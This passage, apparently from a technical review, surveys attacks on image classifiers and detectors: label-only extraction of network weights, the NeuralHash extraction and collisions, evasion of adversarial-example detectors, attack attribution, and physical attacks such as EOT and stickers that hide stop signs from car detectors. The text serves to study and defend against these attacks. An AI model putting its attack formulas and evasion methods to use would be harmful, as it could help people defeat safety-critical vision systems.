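An attacker who sees only labels can't measure slopes but can look for bends in the boundary between two labels. This boundary consists of flat pieces and can bend where a unit switches. The attacker finds a point on the boundary as HopSkipJump does, follows the boundary until it bends, and measures its direction on each side of the bend. Determining a unit's weights takes more than one bend, and two suitable bends can be enough for a unit in the first layer.

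*Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2024) presented the first attack of this kind meant to match the hidden network on all inputs, but it too needed exponential time to find the signs. In 2025, a group that included Carlini and the cryptographer Adi Shamir proposed a faster method. *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025) then showed that the method could still take exponential time as networks got deeper. A single unit that is almost always on can block the attack, because the attacker rarely sees it switch.

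*End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (Ito, Miura and Todo, 2026) reports the first complete label-only extraction of trained networks with several hidden layers. An earlier complete demonstration used an untrained network whose designers had chosen weights that made the signs much easier to find.

They improved the step that finds the signs. On the side of a bend where the unit is on, its weights help to set the direction of the boundary, so the weights and that direction tend to be more closely aligned there. The program compares the alignment on both sides of about 50 bends, and can reuse bends it has already found. In a test on an MNIST network with layers of 128 units, the program was given error-free versions of the other information it needed, and it got 506 of 510 signs right. The older method got 337 right from the same bends. *Normal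 Alignment* (2026) also uses the directions of the boundary to find signs.

The table compares the complete extractions. For the raw-output attacks, it gives the error in the copied network's output. In the two rows for Liu and colleagues, this error is relative to the size of the true output.

| Attack | Model returns | Hidden layers | Queries | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and colleagues | Raw output | 1 of 128 units (MNIST) | 3 million | Error below 0.0000001 |
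| Liu and colleagues | Raw output | 8 of 8 units (MNIST) | 300 million | Error up to 0.00003 on 75% of inputs |
| Liu and colleagues | Raw output | 8 of 8 units (CIFAR-10) | 930 million | Error up to 0.0004 on 74% of inputs |
| Ito and colleagues | Label only | 4 of 16 units (MNIST) | 5.3 billion | Same label on 98.5% of inputs |
| Ito and colleagues | Label only | 6 of 16 units (MNIST) | 106 billion | Same label on 99.9% of inputs |

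The inputs in the last two rows were random noise, so the percentages do not show how often the copy and the original agree on handwritten digits. But the copy's weights were very accurate. With each unit's weights scaled to length 1, the largest error for any unit was 0.00000934.

### How far this is from a production classifier

The largest network that Ito and colleagues extracted has about 14,000 parameters, while ResNet-50 has about 25 million. Sending 106 billion queries one after another, at 20 milliseconds each, would take about 67 years.

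The attacks also require that the attacker can send any numbers as input and that the model calculates with high precision, conditions an image service would not normally provide. Liu and colleagues searched inputs with values from −1,000 to 1,000, far outside the range for pixels. A service that accepts ordinary image files would reject such inputs, and its rounding would hinder these attacks, as it does ZOO.

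Architecture is another obstacle. Carlini and colleagues say their attack would fail on a network with smooth units, which have no sudden changes in slope. Vision transformers such as ViT-B use smooth units. According to *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (2026), researchers extended the attacks to convolutional networks that year, but nobody has a label-only attack on convolutional networks with max-pooling, such as ResNet-50.

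An attacker who only wants adversarial examples has little reason to recover the weights first. With the 300 million queries that Liu and colleagues used on the small MNIST network, GRAPE could attack about 1.4 million digits directly.

### Taking the model from a device

A phone that runs a model locally has to store a copy of it, so the phone's owner may be able to extract the weights without querying the model. Companies try to prevent this by obfuscating the software, but Carlini and colleagues call this protection weak.

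Apple's NeuralHash is a well-known example. In August 2021, Apple announced that iPhones would compare photographs being uploaded to iCloud with a list of known child sexual abuse images. NeuralHash was the neural network that turned each photograph into a 96-bit code, called a hash, which was supposed to stay the same if someone resized or compressed the picture. Within two weeks of the announcement, a developer using the name Asuhariet Ygvar had found the network in a released version of iOS and published instructions for extracting it and converting it to a standard format.

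Within hours, Cory Cornelius posted a collision, two pictures that look different but have the same hash. One was a photograph of a dog and the other looked like grey static. Collisions matter because an attacker could try to give a harmless picture the same hash as a picture on the list.

Apple replied that the extracted network was a generic version and not the final one. It also said that its servers would check any matches with a second, secret hash, and that people would review the pictures before Apple reported anyone. Apple was therefore still relying partly on secrecy. It abandoned the plan in December 2022.

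Weights can also leak through a side channel, which is a physical trace of a computation such as its timing or the chip's electromagnetic radiation. In *CSI NN* (2019), Lejla Batina and colleagues used electromagnetic signals to reverse-engineer neural networks. Carlini and colleagues cite this work as evidence that an attacker can steal a model without any queries, but they report that their own attack is 2²⁰ (about a million) times more precise. The difference may not matter much for adversarial noise, because small errors in the weights leave most of the gradient signs that FGSM uses unchanged.

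### Is secrecy a real protection?

The case for keeping weights secret is that it makes attacks slower and easier to notice. An attacker with the weights can work in private, while one without them may have to send many queries, which the owner can count, limit or block. Carlini and colleagues add that white-box access also helps attackers reconstruct private training data, such as the faces of specific people. They suggest defending against extraction by detecting the attack, adding noise to the computation, and returning only labels. Attacks that need only labels have since made returning only labels a weaker defence, at least for very small networks.

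The case against relying on secrecy is that attackers can often do without the weights. The transfer attacks in the previous section misled commercial models on more than half of the pictures, using only public surrogates. Surrogates can also defeat detectors with a trained classifier. Demchenko and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Carlini and Hany Farid in which noise from a surrogate cut a detector's AUROC from 0.95 to 0.22. Secrecy is also hard to restore. Replacing a stolen encryption key takes moments, but replacing a stolen network means training a new one, and noise computed on the old network may still work on the new one.

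One proposed remedy is to make stolen weights useless without a key. *SpanKey* (Yan, 2026) trains a network to work properly only if the user adds a secret pattern to its internal values. But Yan says the method fails if an attacker has the weights and a small amount of labelled data, which is the situation after a theft.

Keeping the weights secret therefore protects a privately trained model on a company's own servers much better than a model on a phone or one built from public parts. Even for the private model, the main benefit is that each attack takes more effort.

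## Can a defender work back from an altered image to the attack?

A defender who suspects that a picture is adversarial can try detection, estimation or attribution. Detection means deciding whether someone altered the picture. Estimation means working out the perturbation, which the defender can then subtract to recover the original picture. Attribution means identifying the method that produced the perturbation, or the model the attacker used to compute it. The tasks get harder in that order. A detector gives a yes or a no, while an estimate for a 224 by 224 colour picture consists of 150,528 numbers. Attribution works much better with a good estimate than with the altered picture alone.

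DARPA's Reverse Engineering of Deceptions (RED) programme is mainly about attribution. It aims to produce software that automatically recovers an attack's toolchain (the tools and processes behind it), which may help to identify the attacker. The programme also covers fake images, video, audio and text made to deceive people. According to Route Fifty's *Reverse-engineering deception-based attacks* (2020), it would develop algorithms for identifying toolchains in its first phase and build large databases of them in its second. DARPA also supported Gong and colleagues' work on estimation.

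### Detectors and attackers who know about them

Detectors often do well against an attacker who doesn't know about them. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detectors from seven papers against such an attacker and against two better-informed ones. One had the weights of both the classifier and the detector. The other knew how the defender had trained the detector but did not have its weights.

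The simplest detector is a second network that learns to tell adversarial pictures from ordinary ones. On MNIST, one such network caught 98% of the adversarial examples from an attacker who was unaware of it. An attacker with the detector's weights can get past it by treating "caught" as one more label. Carlini and Wagner gave this label the logit

(detector's output + 1) × highest logit of any ordinary label

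where a positive output means that the detector classes the picture as adversarial. Take the toy network with logits of 5 for "dog", 3 for "cat" and 0 for "ostrich". If the detector's output is 0.2, the logit for "caught" is 6, which is the highest. If the output is −0.2, "caught" gets 4 and "dog" wins. The classifier and the detector now behave like a single classifier with an extra label, so the attacker can run the usual Carlini–Wagner attack on the pair and aim for "ostrich". This worked every time, and the average L2 norm of the perturbation rose only from 2.05 to 2.31.

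Attackers could also succeed without the detector's weights. Against a similar detector, Carlini and Wagner computed the noise on a surrogate trained on different images of digits. This noise fooled the defender's version 98% of the time, the same rate as against a classifier with no detector, and was only 4% larger than the noise needed there.

One detector worked on MNIST digits because the pixels near the edge are almost always completely black, and an ordinary attack brightens them slightly. An attacker can evade it by leaving those pixels unchanged. On CIFAR-10, the same method showed no difference between adversarial and ordinary pictures.

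A detector must also avoid flagging ordinary pictures. One that examined the classifier's inner layers caught 99% of examples from simple attacks such as FGSM, but only 81% of Carlini–Wagner examples, and it wrongly flagged 28% of ordinary pictures. If one picture in 10,000 is adversarial, a 28% false-alarm rate means about 2,800 false alarms for each adversarial picture. Even a 1% rate, at which Carlini and Wagner recommend comparing detectors, would mean about 100.

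The best of the ten detectors runs each picture through the classifier many times, randomly switching off some units each time, and flags the picture if the answers vary too much. It caught 95% of adversarial examples on CIFAR-10 when the attacker didn't know about it, and still caught 60% of those from Carlini and Wagner's first attack designed to evade it. They then changed the objective so that the noise had to work on many versions of the network at once, each with some units randomly switched off, and 98% of attempts succeeded. On CIFAR-10, the noise had to be about five times as large, but it was still invisible.

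### Have newer detectors solved the problem?

Several recent papers test their detectors against informed attackers from the start. *USAD* (2026) gives the attacker full access to the classifier and the detector, and the attacker looks for noise that raises the classifier's loss while keeping the detector's score low. *GeoDetect* (2026) describes similar tests for vision-language models, though in one test the attacker lacks the clean pictures that the detector uses for comparison. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025) counts an attack as fully successful only if the classifier gets the picture wrong and the detector misses the attack. If 90% of attacks fool the classifier and the detector misses 10% of those, then 9% of attacks are fully successful.

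This is better practice than in 2017, but a detector's designers still choose the attacks that test it. If Carlini and Wagner had stopped after their first informed attack on the best detector, the detector would have looked fairly strong. *GraphRectify* (2026) says informed attackers can often get past detectors that seem reliable in ordinary tests. There may also be a more basic limit, because Florian Tramèr argues in a 2022 paper, cited in *Learning to Verify* (2026), that detecting adversarial examples is nearly as hard as classifying them.

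A detector can also watch for suspicious sequences of queries instead of judging each picture separately. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality and Robust Similarity* (2026) reports that an informed attack still got past its detector, but only by adding a lot of noise. Watching queries could help against query attacks such as Square Attack, but not against an attacker who sends only one finished picture. The recent tests are not strong enough to overturn the 2017 result for an attacker who has the weights.

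### Removing the noise is not the same as recovering it

A defender can often undo the effect of the noise without finding out what the noise was. Gong and colleagues showed this by running PGD on adversarial pictures in reverse, towards the correct label, which they assumed the defender knew. In one version, this restored the correct label 99.8% of the time. But it added new noise, and the average L2 distance from the original picture rose from 20.6 to 27.5. When they added the resulting estimate of the attack's noise to the original picture, it produced the attack's wrong label only 4.8% of the time.

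An ordinary denoiser learns to output a picture close to the original, but a small error can change the label when a larger one doesn't. The four-pixel picture from earlier was (0.6, 0.4, 0.5, 0.7), with the label "dog". Suppose one denoiser returns (0.6, 0.61, 0.5, 0.7) and another returns (0.7, 0.4, 0.6, 0.6). The first has a total error of 0.21 and the second 0.3, but the first picture scores −0.02 and is labelled "ostrich", while the second scores 0.7 and is still labelled "dog".

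Gong and colleagues therefore trained a denoiser to get the labels right as well as the pixels. Write x for the original picture, x′ for the altered one and x̂ for the denoiser's output. The estimated perturbation is x′ − x̂, and adding it to the original gives a reconstructed attack, x̂′ = x + (x′ − x̂). Training minimises

|x̂ − x| + λ · [ CE(f(x̂), f(x)) + CE(f(x̂′), f(x′)) ]

where f is a fixed classifier, CE is the cross-entropy between its two outputs, and λ sets the weight of the labels relative to the pixels. The first cross-entropy term makes the classifier respond to the restored picture as it does to the original. The second makes it respond to the estimated perturbation as it does to the true one. During training, the program also crops the pictures and pastes parts of one into another, which improved both the pixels and the labels.

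The training set contained 37,500 adversarial ImageNet pictures, made with FGSM, PGD and Carlini–Wagner attacks on five networks. The table shows results on 28,000 other pictures from the same attacks and networks. Denoised smoothing, an earlier method, also trains on the label of the restored picture, but not on the label of the reconstructed attack.

| Method | Average pixel error (L2) | Restored picture gets the original label | Reconstructed attack gets the same wrong label |
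|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary denoiser | 9.32 | 42.8% | 72.0% |
| Denoised smoothing | 19.19 | 86.6% | 72.5% |
| Gong and colleagues | 13.04 | 85.7% | 80.4% |

The ordinary denoiser had the smallest pixel error but restored the label less than half the time. Denoised smoothing restored labels as well as the new method did, but was worse at recovering the attack. The perturbations that the new method recovered also worked as attacks. Those that Gong and colleagues recovered from PGD attacks on ResNet-50 fooled four other networks in 77.5% to 90% of attempts.

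The method's results on new kinds of attack vary. For AutoAttack, which was not in the training set, it restored the correct label 94.6% of the time and reproduced the wrong label 88.4% of the time. For Wasserstein attacks, which shift brightness between nearby pixels, it restored the correct label 97.5% of the time but reproduced the wrong label only 37.5% of the time, so a defender would usually recover the right label but not the right perturbation.

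Like the detectors, the denoiser did much worse against an attacker who had its weights and searched for noise that would survive denoising. With a large noise budget of 20/255, this attacker reduced the rate of restored labels to 36.3%.

### Identifying the method or the model

Different attacks leave different patterns in an image, and a network can learn to tell them apart. Goebel, Bunk and colleagues (2021), in *Attribution of Gradient Based Adversarial Attacks for Reverse Engineering of Deceptions*, trained a network to sort ImageNet pictures into 13 classes. One class was for unaltered pictures, and the other 12 were for FGSM and PGD attacks with various settings on the networks ResNet-50 and VGG16. Its average accuracy was 92.8%, but it wrongly attributed 13.6% of the unaltered pictures to an attack.

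The "unseen" attacks in that study were only new settings of FGSM and PGD, and even these caused trouble. Goebel and colleagues tried to estimate how many steps a PGD attack had taken when the true number was 8, 12 or 16. Their three methods had typical errors (root mean square) of 3.4 to 4.2 steps. Always guessing 12 would give an error of about 3.3 if the three numbers were equally common.

*Reverse engineering adversarial attacks with fingerprints from adversarial examples* (Nicholson and Emanuele, 2023) sorts attacks into 17 classes: four attacks with four perturbation budgets each, and a patch attack, which changes only a confined area of the image. A network given the true perturbations identified the class 99.4% of the time. A defender doesn't have the true perturbation, and a network given only the altered images was right 54.8% of the time.

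Nicholson and Emanuele closed much of the gap by estimating the noise. They compressed the altered picture as a JPEG, which tends to remove faint noise, and subtracted the result from the altered picture. Accuracy rose to 85.05%, but it fell to 72.1% when they added four more PGD budgets that were closer together. They did not test unknown attacks or attackers who try to disguise their method.

Identifying the model is harder, because the model influences the noise only through its gradients or its outputs. In *Can Adversarial Examples Be Parsed to Reveal Victim Model Information?*, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2023) attacked 135 convolutional networks, covering every combination of five architectures, three filter sizes, three activation functions and three levels of sparsity (the share of weights set to zero). They then used a second network to try to infer these properties from the attacks.

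The table shows some results for one architecture on CIFAR-10. The figures are the average accuracy for filter size, unit type and sparsity. Each has three possible values, so random guessing would score about 33%.

| Attack | From the altered picture | From an estimated perturbation | From the true perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 78.8% | 94.2% | 96.9% |
| PGD (L∞) | 66.6% | 83.2% | 95.1% |
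| Carlini–Wagner | 35.4% | 64.5% | 96.7% |
| NES | 40.8% | 58.9% | 83.3% |
| Square Attack (L∞) | 38.9% | 44.1% | 44.4% |

Carlini–Wagner noise contains a lot of information about the model, but the noise is so faint that a defender without the true perturbation loses much of that information. Square Attack noise reveals little about the model even with the true perturbation, because the attack's random search depends less on the model's details.

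These figures are for attack types in the second network's training data. The network had difficulty with other types, although training on one attack helped with similar ones, such as PGD and FGSM under L∞. Training on a mixture of four attacks improved the results for every attack except Square Attack.

Gong and colleagues suggest another way to deal with an unfamiliar attack. The defender denoises the picture, runs every known attack on the result, and looks for the attack whose perturbation is most similar to the one under investigation. In their example, the unfamiliar attack was PGD on AlexNet, which was not in their collection, and the method matched it to PGD on VGG19, the most similar network they had. They give only this one example, so it is unclear how often the approach works.

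If an attacker computes noise on a surrogate, attribution points to the surrogate, not the model under attack. Yao and colleagues found that attribution works best for noise that transfers badly. Their program most often confused networks that differed only in sparsity, and noise transferred easily between those networks. This is probably because similar networks have similar gradients, which help noise transfer but make it hard to tell which network the noise came from. The attacks most useful to someone without the target's weights are therefore often the hardest to trace.

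Correctly identifying the method and model used in an attack may not reveal who carried it out, because anyone can run PGD on a downloaded copy of ResNet-50. *Adversarial Attack Attribution* (2021) suggests that identifying both could help to characterise attackers who keep using the same combination. That might link several attacks to each other.

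## Does the noise still work on a real object seen from different distances and angles?

Faint noise made for one digital image often stops working when someone prints the image and a camera views it from another distance or angle. Noise calculated for many views at once can work on a real object, but people can usually see it.

In the digital attacks, the attacker chose every number that reached the model. Someone who attacks a real stop sign controls only the surface of the sign. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, list the main obstacles:

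- The camera's distance and angle keep changing, and so do the light and the weather.
- The attacker can't alter the background, which changes with the viewpoint.
- The camera may not pick up very small differences in colour.
- A printer can't produce every colour, and it gets others slightly wrong.

The four-pixel picture shows why distance matters. The original was (0.6, 0.4, 0.5, 0.7), which the classifier labelled "dog", and the altered version was (0.5, 0.5, 0.4, 0.8), which it labelled "ostrich". From further away, each camera pixel covers a larger part of the surface. Suppose the camera averages the first pixel with the second and the third with the fourth. Both pictures become (0.5, 0.5, 0.6, 0.6), and the classifier labels both "dog". The noise is still on the paper, but the camera averages it out before the image reaches the model. A coarser pattern, which changes neighbouring pixels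 in the same direction, would survive.

### Photographs of printed noise

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, ran one of the first tests with a real camera. They used the weights of Inception v3 to compute the noise, and did nothing to help it survive being printed and photographed. They printed clean and altered pictures on an office printer, then photographed the pages in ordinary indoor light with a handheld phone pointed roughly straight at the page. A program used codes in the corners of each page to straighten the photograph and crop each picture to its original shape.

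They also introduced the destruction rate, which is the share of attacked pictures that the model gets right again after they are printed and photographed. It counts only pictures that the model classified correctly before the attack and wrongly after it. The table shows results for a budget of 16 grey levels, with about 100 pictures per row. The iterative attacks are the earlier version of PGD, without the random start.

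| Attack | Accuracy on altered files | Accuracy on photographs of altered pictures | Accuracy on photographs of clean pictures | Destruction rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 36.3% | 36.4% | 79.8% | 12.5% |
| Iterative, any wrong label | 28.4% | 49.0% | 72.9% | 40.4% |
| Iterative, least likely label | 1.0% | 60.0% | 71.1% | 72.2% |

The attack that worked best on digital files, which aims noise at the label the model considers least likely, was the least effective once the images were printed and photographed. When each pixel could change by at most 4 grey levels, the model classified 75.8% of the altered pictures correctly after printing, compared with 76.8% of the clean ones. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that iterative attacks like this one rely on subtler patterns, which printing and photography destroy more easily.

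In a second test, the researchers used only pictures whose altered files the model mislabeled with at least 80% confidence. This selection did not always help the attacker. The destruction rate fell to 5.1% for FGSM but rose to 60.0% for the untargeted iterative attack. The iterative attack's high confidence probably depended on an exact arrangement of pixel values.

To find out which part of the process did the damage, they simulated several changes separately. Changes in brightness and contrast destroyed less than 5% of the FGSM and untargeted iterative examples. Blur, random noise and JPEG compression destroyed far more, up to 80% to 90% of examples from the iterative attacks.

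These were easy conditions for the attacker, because the camera faced the page and the program corrected most of the change in size and angle. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, notes that nobody had tested these prints under more extreme changes of view.

*Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) repeated the experiment with a newer phone and budgets of 2 to 16 grey levels. This time, printing destroyed the noise from ordinary FGSM and PGD, and the model classified the pictures correctly. The attacks worked once they used a straight-through estimator, which computes the loss from the model's answer to a photograph of the print, then passes the gradient back as if printing had changed nothing. Accuracy on the photographs fell to zero in many cases, although the same noise worked poorly on the digital files. Faint noise can survive printing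 if the attack accounts for it, at least when a program crops and straightens the photographs.

### Stop signs from a moving car

A car's camera captures a sign from many distances and angles, and nobody straightens the images first. In *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) tested whether printed noise would still work under these conditions. Their main target was YOLO, an object detector. Unlike a classifier, a detector has to locate each object in a picture and draw a box around it, as well as label it.

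The researchers photographed 180 stop signs from a car and cropped the first 100 photographs to the sign. They altered each one with FGSM, L-BFGS and an iterative attack, aiming to make YOLO detect nothing. They set the FGSM budget at 51 grey levels, far more than usual, to give the attack the best chance of working. They printed the signs on A4 paper and photographed them from 0.5 and 1.5 metres. Since the prints were much smaller than real signs, these distances correspond to several metres on the road.

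They also used the other 30 photographs to compute noise for a traffic-sign classifier. The table shows how often the detector found a stop sign and, in brackets, that rate relative to the rate for clean prints at the same distance.

| Printed sign | 0.5 metres | 1.5 metres |
|---|---|---|
| Clean (100 signs) | 65% | 28% |
| FGSM, made for YOLO | 57% (88%) | 29% (104%) |
| Iterative, made for YOLO | 29% (45%) | 27% (96%) |
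| L-BFGS, made for YOLO | 34% (52%) | 33% (118%) |
| Clean (30 signs) | 67% | 30% |
| FGSM, made for the classifier | 47% (70%) | 7% (23%) |
| Iterative, made for the classifier | 40% (60%) | 20% (67%) |
| L-BFGS, made for the classifier | 67% (100%) | 34% (113%) |

The iterative attack hid more than half of the signs that YOLO would otherwise have detected from 0.5 metres away, but it made almost no difference from 1.5 metres.

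Lu and colleagues then printed larger signs, still smaller than real ones, and fixed them one at a time to a real stop sign. They drove towards it several times with a camera on the windscreen and ran YOLO on two frames per second. YOLO mistook one altered sign for a "sports ball" in two frames and recognised it in all the others. The researchers attributed both errors mostly to low resolution and YOLO's ordinary mistakes. In a laboratory test, YOLO classified an altered sign as a "toilet" from one angle at about 20 centimetres, and as a stop sign from every other angle. The researchers concluded that a car could ignore such errors by taking a majority vote over several frames.

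The evidence for this conclusion is weaker than the paper's title suggests. At 1.5 metres, YOLO missed 72% of the clean signs, so the test could hardly show whether the noise hid any more. FGSM noise made for the classifier worked better at the greater distance, but with only 30 signs, the drop from 30% to 7% means that YOLO found two signs instead of nine. According to the paper's notes, YOLO produced all the detection rates, which would make the last three rows a test of transfer. Lu and colleagues attribute the stronger effect at the greater distance to the classifier noise's coarser pattern, which a camera can pick up from further away. So a pattern may work best at a particular distance, which need not be the shortest.

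They also admit that their attack on YOLO was inefficient because it targeted irrelevant outputs, such as box coordinates. None of the attacks was designed to produce noise that would work at more than one distance. The paper ends with the question of whether anyone could make an example that works in most viewing conditions.

### Expectation Over Transformation

Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, answered with a method that builds the changes of view into the calculation. An ordinary targeted attack looks for an altered picture x′ that maximises log P(y | x′), where P(y | x′) is the model's score for the target label y. In the physical world, the model receives t(x′) instead, where t is everything that happens to the picture on the way, such as rotation, shrinking or a change of light. The attacker can't know t in advance but can choose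 a range T of likely transformations. Expectation Over Transformation, or EOT, maximises the average over that range:

average over t in T of [ log P(y | t(x′)) − λ · d(t(x′), t(x)) ]

Here d measures how different the altered and original pictures look in the same view, and λ sets how heavily the program penalises that difference. The program calculates d in a colour space where pairs of colours the same distance apart look roughly equally different to people.

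No program can try every possible view, so EOT estimates the average from random samples:

1. Draw a set of random transformations from T.
2. Apply each one to the current picture and run the model on the results.
3. Work backwards through the model and the transformation, which gives a gradient for each view.
4. Average the gradients, change the picture slightly in that direction, and repeat with new transformations.

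Averaging gives little weight to a change that helps in one view but hurts in most others. This is still a white-box attack, because step 3 needs the model's weights. It also needs a transformation with a known derivative.

For a solid object, the attacker changes the texture, the pattern of colours on the surface. In a given pose, each pixel of the rendered picture is a weighted sum of texture points plus a constant, so the rendering is Mx + b, where x is the texture and b contains the constants. The matrix M contains the weights, which determine where each part of the texture appears. If g is the gradient for the rendered picture, the gradient for the texture is Mᵀg, which sends each pixel's gradient back to the surface points that the pixel shows.

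Suppose one pixel takes 70% of its colour from one texture point and 30% from another, and its gradient is 2. The two points receive gradients of 1.4 and 0.6. Points on the far side of the object receive no gradient from that view, so the program needs other poses to work out their colours. Athalye and colleagues averaged over 40 views at each step and reused up to 32 of them in the next, because computing M for a new pose takes time.

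The first test of EOT used 1,000 ImageNet photographs, with a random target label for each and Inception v3 as the model. The transformations rotated each picture by up to 22.5 degrees either way, scaled it by 0.9 to 1.4, moved it, changed its brightness and added random noise. Across 1,000 new transformations of each picture, the model gave the target label 96.4% of the time on average. In a simulation with ten 3D objects and 20 target labels for each, the average was 83.4%, though some of the 200 combinations had much lower rates.

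They then had two objects 3D-printed in colour, a turtle with the target "rifle" and a baseball with the target "espresso". For these, the program also simulated camera noise, a wider range of lighting and errors in the printed colours. The researchers walked around each object and took 100 photographs.

| Object | Target label | Another wrong label | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turtle | 82 | 16 | 2 |
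| Baseball | 59 | 31 | 10 |

The model recognised unaltered prints of both objects every time. Many of the other wrong labels were related to the target label, such as "revolver" or "holster" for the turtle.

The turtle shows that one pattern can fool a classifier from nearly every side, but it answers Lu and colleagues' point about distance less fully. For the 3D objects, the simulated camera distance ranged only from 2.5 to 3 units, so the furthest view was 1.2 times as far away as the nearest. A car approaching a sign covers a much wider range of distances, and EOT guarantees nothing outside the range the attacker chose.

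### Why more views need more noise

An attacker can make the noise work over a wider range, but only by changing the pixels more. In the four-pixel example, an attacker who cares only about the near view has to change each pixel by just over 0.08 to get the label "ostrich". To fool the classifier in the blended view as well, the attacker has to raise the average of the first two pixels from 0.5 to above 0.8. That means brightening both by just over 0.3, nearly four times the change needed for the near view alone.

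Brightening the first pixel also has opposite effects in the two views, helping "dog" in the near view and "ostrich" in the far, blended one. The attacker has to brighten it for the far view and use the other pixels to make up for the loss in the near one. Each extra view adds a condition that the same pattern has to meet, so the smallest pattern that meets them all either stays the same size or grows.

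Athalye and colleagues found the same tendency. Rotation alone required less noise than rotation, movement and scaling together, and solid objects generally required more than flat pictures. If the range of transformations is too wide, no pattern works. Their extreme example is a transformation that replaces every pixel with a random value, which leaves nothing of the attacker's pattern. Because EOT maximises an average, the pattern it produces may also work less well from a few difficult views so that it works better from the rest.

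### Stickers on a stop sign

Eykholt and colleagues worked on real road signs at about the same time. Their method, Robust Physical Perturbations or RP2, also averages over many views, but it uses photographs of the actual sign from different distances and angles as well as simulated changes. With δ for the perturbation, m for a mask and y for the target label, it minimises:

λ · ‖m·δ‖ + NPS + average over photographs xᵢ of loss(xᵢ + Tᵢ(m·δ), y)

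The mask is 1 where the attacker may put a sticker and 0 everywhere else, which keeps the pattern off the background. Tᵢ turns and scales the pattern to match the sign in photograph i. NPS, the non-printability score, penalises colours that the printer can't produce. For each colour in the pattern, the program multiplies that colour's distances from all the printable colours. If the colour matches a printable one, that distance is zero, so the product is zero and there is no penalty.

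To decide where the stickers should go, the researchers first let the program alter the whole sign, with a penalty that favoured changing few pixels. The changes clustered where the classifier was most sensitive. The researchers then used a mask to confine the changes to those areas and computed the final pattern, a few black and white rectangles that could pass for graffiti or street art.

They attacked a small classifier trained on 17 kinds of American road sign. In the laboratory, they photographed the stickered stop sign from 15 positions, 5 to 40 feet away and at angles of up to 60 degrees. The classifier labelled it "Speed Limit 45" in all 15 pictures. It gave the same label in 84.8% of the frames they sampled from video filmed from a car moving at up to 20 miles per hour. A second classifier, trained mostly on German signs, gave the attacker's label in 80% of the laboratory pictures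 and 87.5% of the video frames.

However, the researchers had cropped the sign out of each picture by hand. The sceptics, Lu, Sibai and colleagues, ran two detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on the published pictures and videos for *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017). Both found the altered signs about as well as real ones. The paper gives no detection rates for this comparison because they thought the result too obvious to need statistics.

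Lu and colleagues argued that close cropping had removed the hardest part of the problem. Cropping each sign to its edges and resizing it makes a distant sign fill the picture as a near one does, with only some loss of detail. A detector has to place its own boxes, which are rarely exact, so the pattern's position in the box varies slightly. The detector can also use the sign's surroundings as evidence.

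A later test by Eykholt and colleagues partly supports this. When they cropped the pictures less precisely, the first classifier gave the attacker's label 70% of the time and the second 60%. Most attempts still worked, so cropping was not the whole explanation. The failure against YOLO and Faster R-CNN may also have a simpler cause, since the stickers had been designed for two other networks. The noise transferred badly to these detectors, but the test leaves open whether a sign designed for a detector would fool it.

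### Signs designed for detectors

Several groups soon tried. According to *ShapeShifter* (Chen, Cornelius and colleagues, 2018), the sceptics themselves made a stop sign that Faster R-CNN missed, but its pattern was so strong that even people had trouble seeing the sign against its background.

ShapeShifter applies EOT to Faster R-CNN, a detector that proposes many regions that might contain an object and then classifies each one. An attacker has to fool the detector in every region that covers the stop sign, so ShapeShifter minimises the average loss across those regions. The detector discards overlapping regions in a step that has no useful gradient. In each round, ShapeShifter therefore runs that step normally, treats the remaining regions as fixed, and computes the gradient through the classification step. It changes only the red part of the sign so that people can still read "STOP".

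The researchers made three strong versions of the sign and drove towards each one in a car park at 5 to 15 miles per hour, with a real stop sign beside it. Faster R-CNN recognised the real sign in every frame.

| Attacker's aim | Frames | Detected as a stop sign | Detected as something else | Nothing detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Person" | 405 | 1 | 190 | 214 |
| "Sports ball" | 445 | 0 | 161 | 284 |
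| Any error | 367 | 0 | 6 | 361 |

The real sign beside it makes this a much better test than the earlier ones, because poor light or resolution can't explain the missed signs. But the altered signs looked obviously strange. Fainter versions did badly indoors, where the one meant to be labelled "person" fooled the detector from only 2 of 15 positions. Even the strong signs mostly failed to fool it at an angle of 60 degrees, which the program had not simulated. They also didn't reliably fool other detectors. Seven others still found a stop sign in at least 12 of the 15 indoor photographs of the "any error" version.

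Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018) adapted RP2 to YOLO v2 in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*. YOLO v2 divides a picture into 361 cells and considers five boxes in each, 1,805 in all. The attack finds the box with the highest probability of "stop sign" and lowers that probability until every box is below the level at which YOLO reports a sign. The program moves and rotates the sign at random during the optimisation because early versions failed as soon as the sign changed position.

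It also replaces the usual penalty on size with a penalty on total variation, the sum of the differences between neighbouring pixels. This produces smoother patterns that work from further away, as expected from the blending example.

They tested a pair of stickers and a full-size poster that covered the sign, filming each from a starting distance of 30 feet until the sign left the picture. They ran the same videos through Faster R-CNN to test whether the attacks also worked on that detector. The table shows the share of frames in which the detector found no stop sign.

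| Detector and place | Poster | Stickers |
|---|---|---|
| YOLO v2, indoors | 85.6% | 85.0% |
| YOLO v2, outdoors | 72.5% | 63.5% |
| Faster R-CNN, indoors | 85.9% | 58.9% |
| Faster R-CNN, outdoors | 40.2% | 18.9% |

Outdoors, YOLO missed the poster in 156 of 215 frames, or 72.5%. The paper gives no comparable rate for an unaltered sign, so some of these misses may be YOLO's ordinary errors. Such errors may explain more of Faster R-CNN's misses, because it reported a sign only if it was at least 80% confident. Still, YOLO had recognised the earlier stickered signs, so its result on the poster suggests that the choice of target model mattered a great deal. By 2018, an attacker with a detector's weights could fool it with a physical sign, which sceptics had claimed nobody could do.

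### Patches

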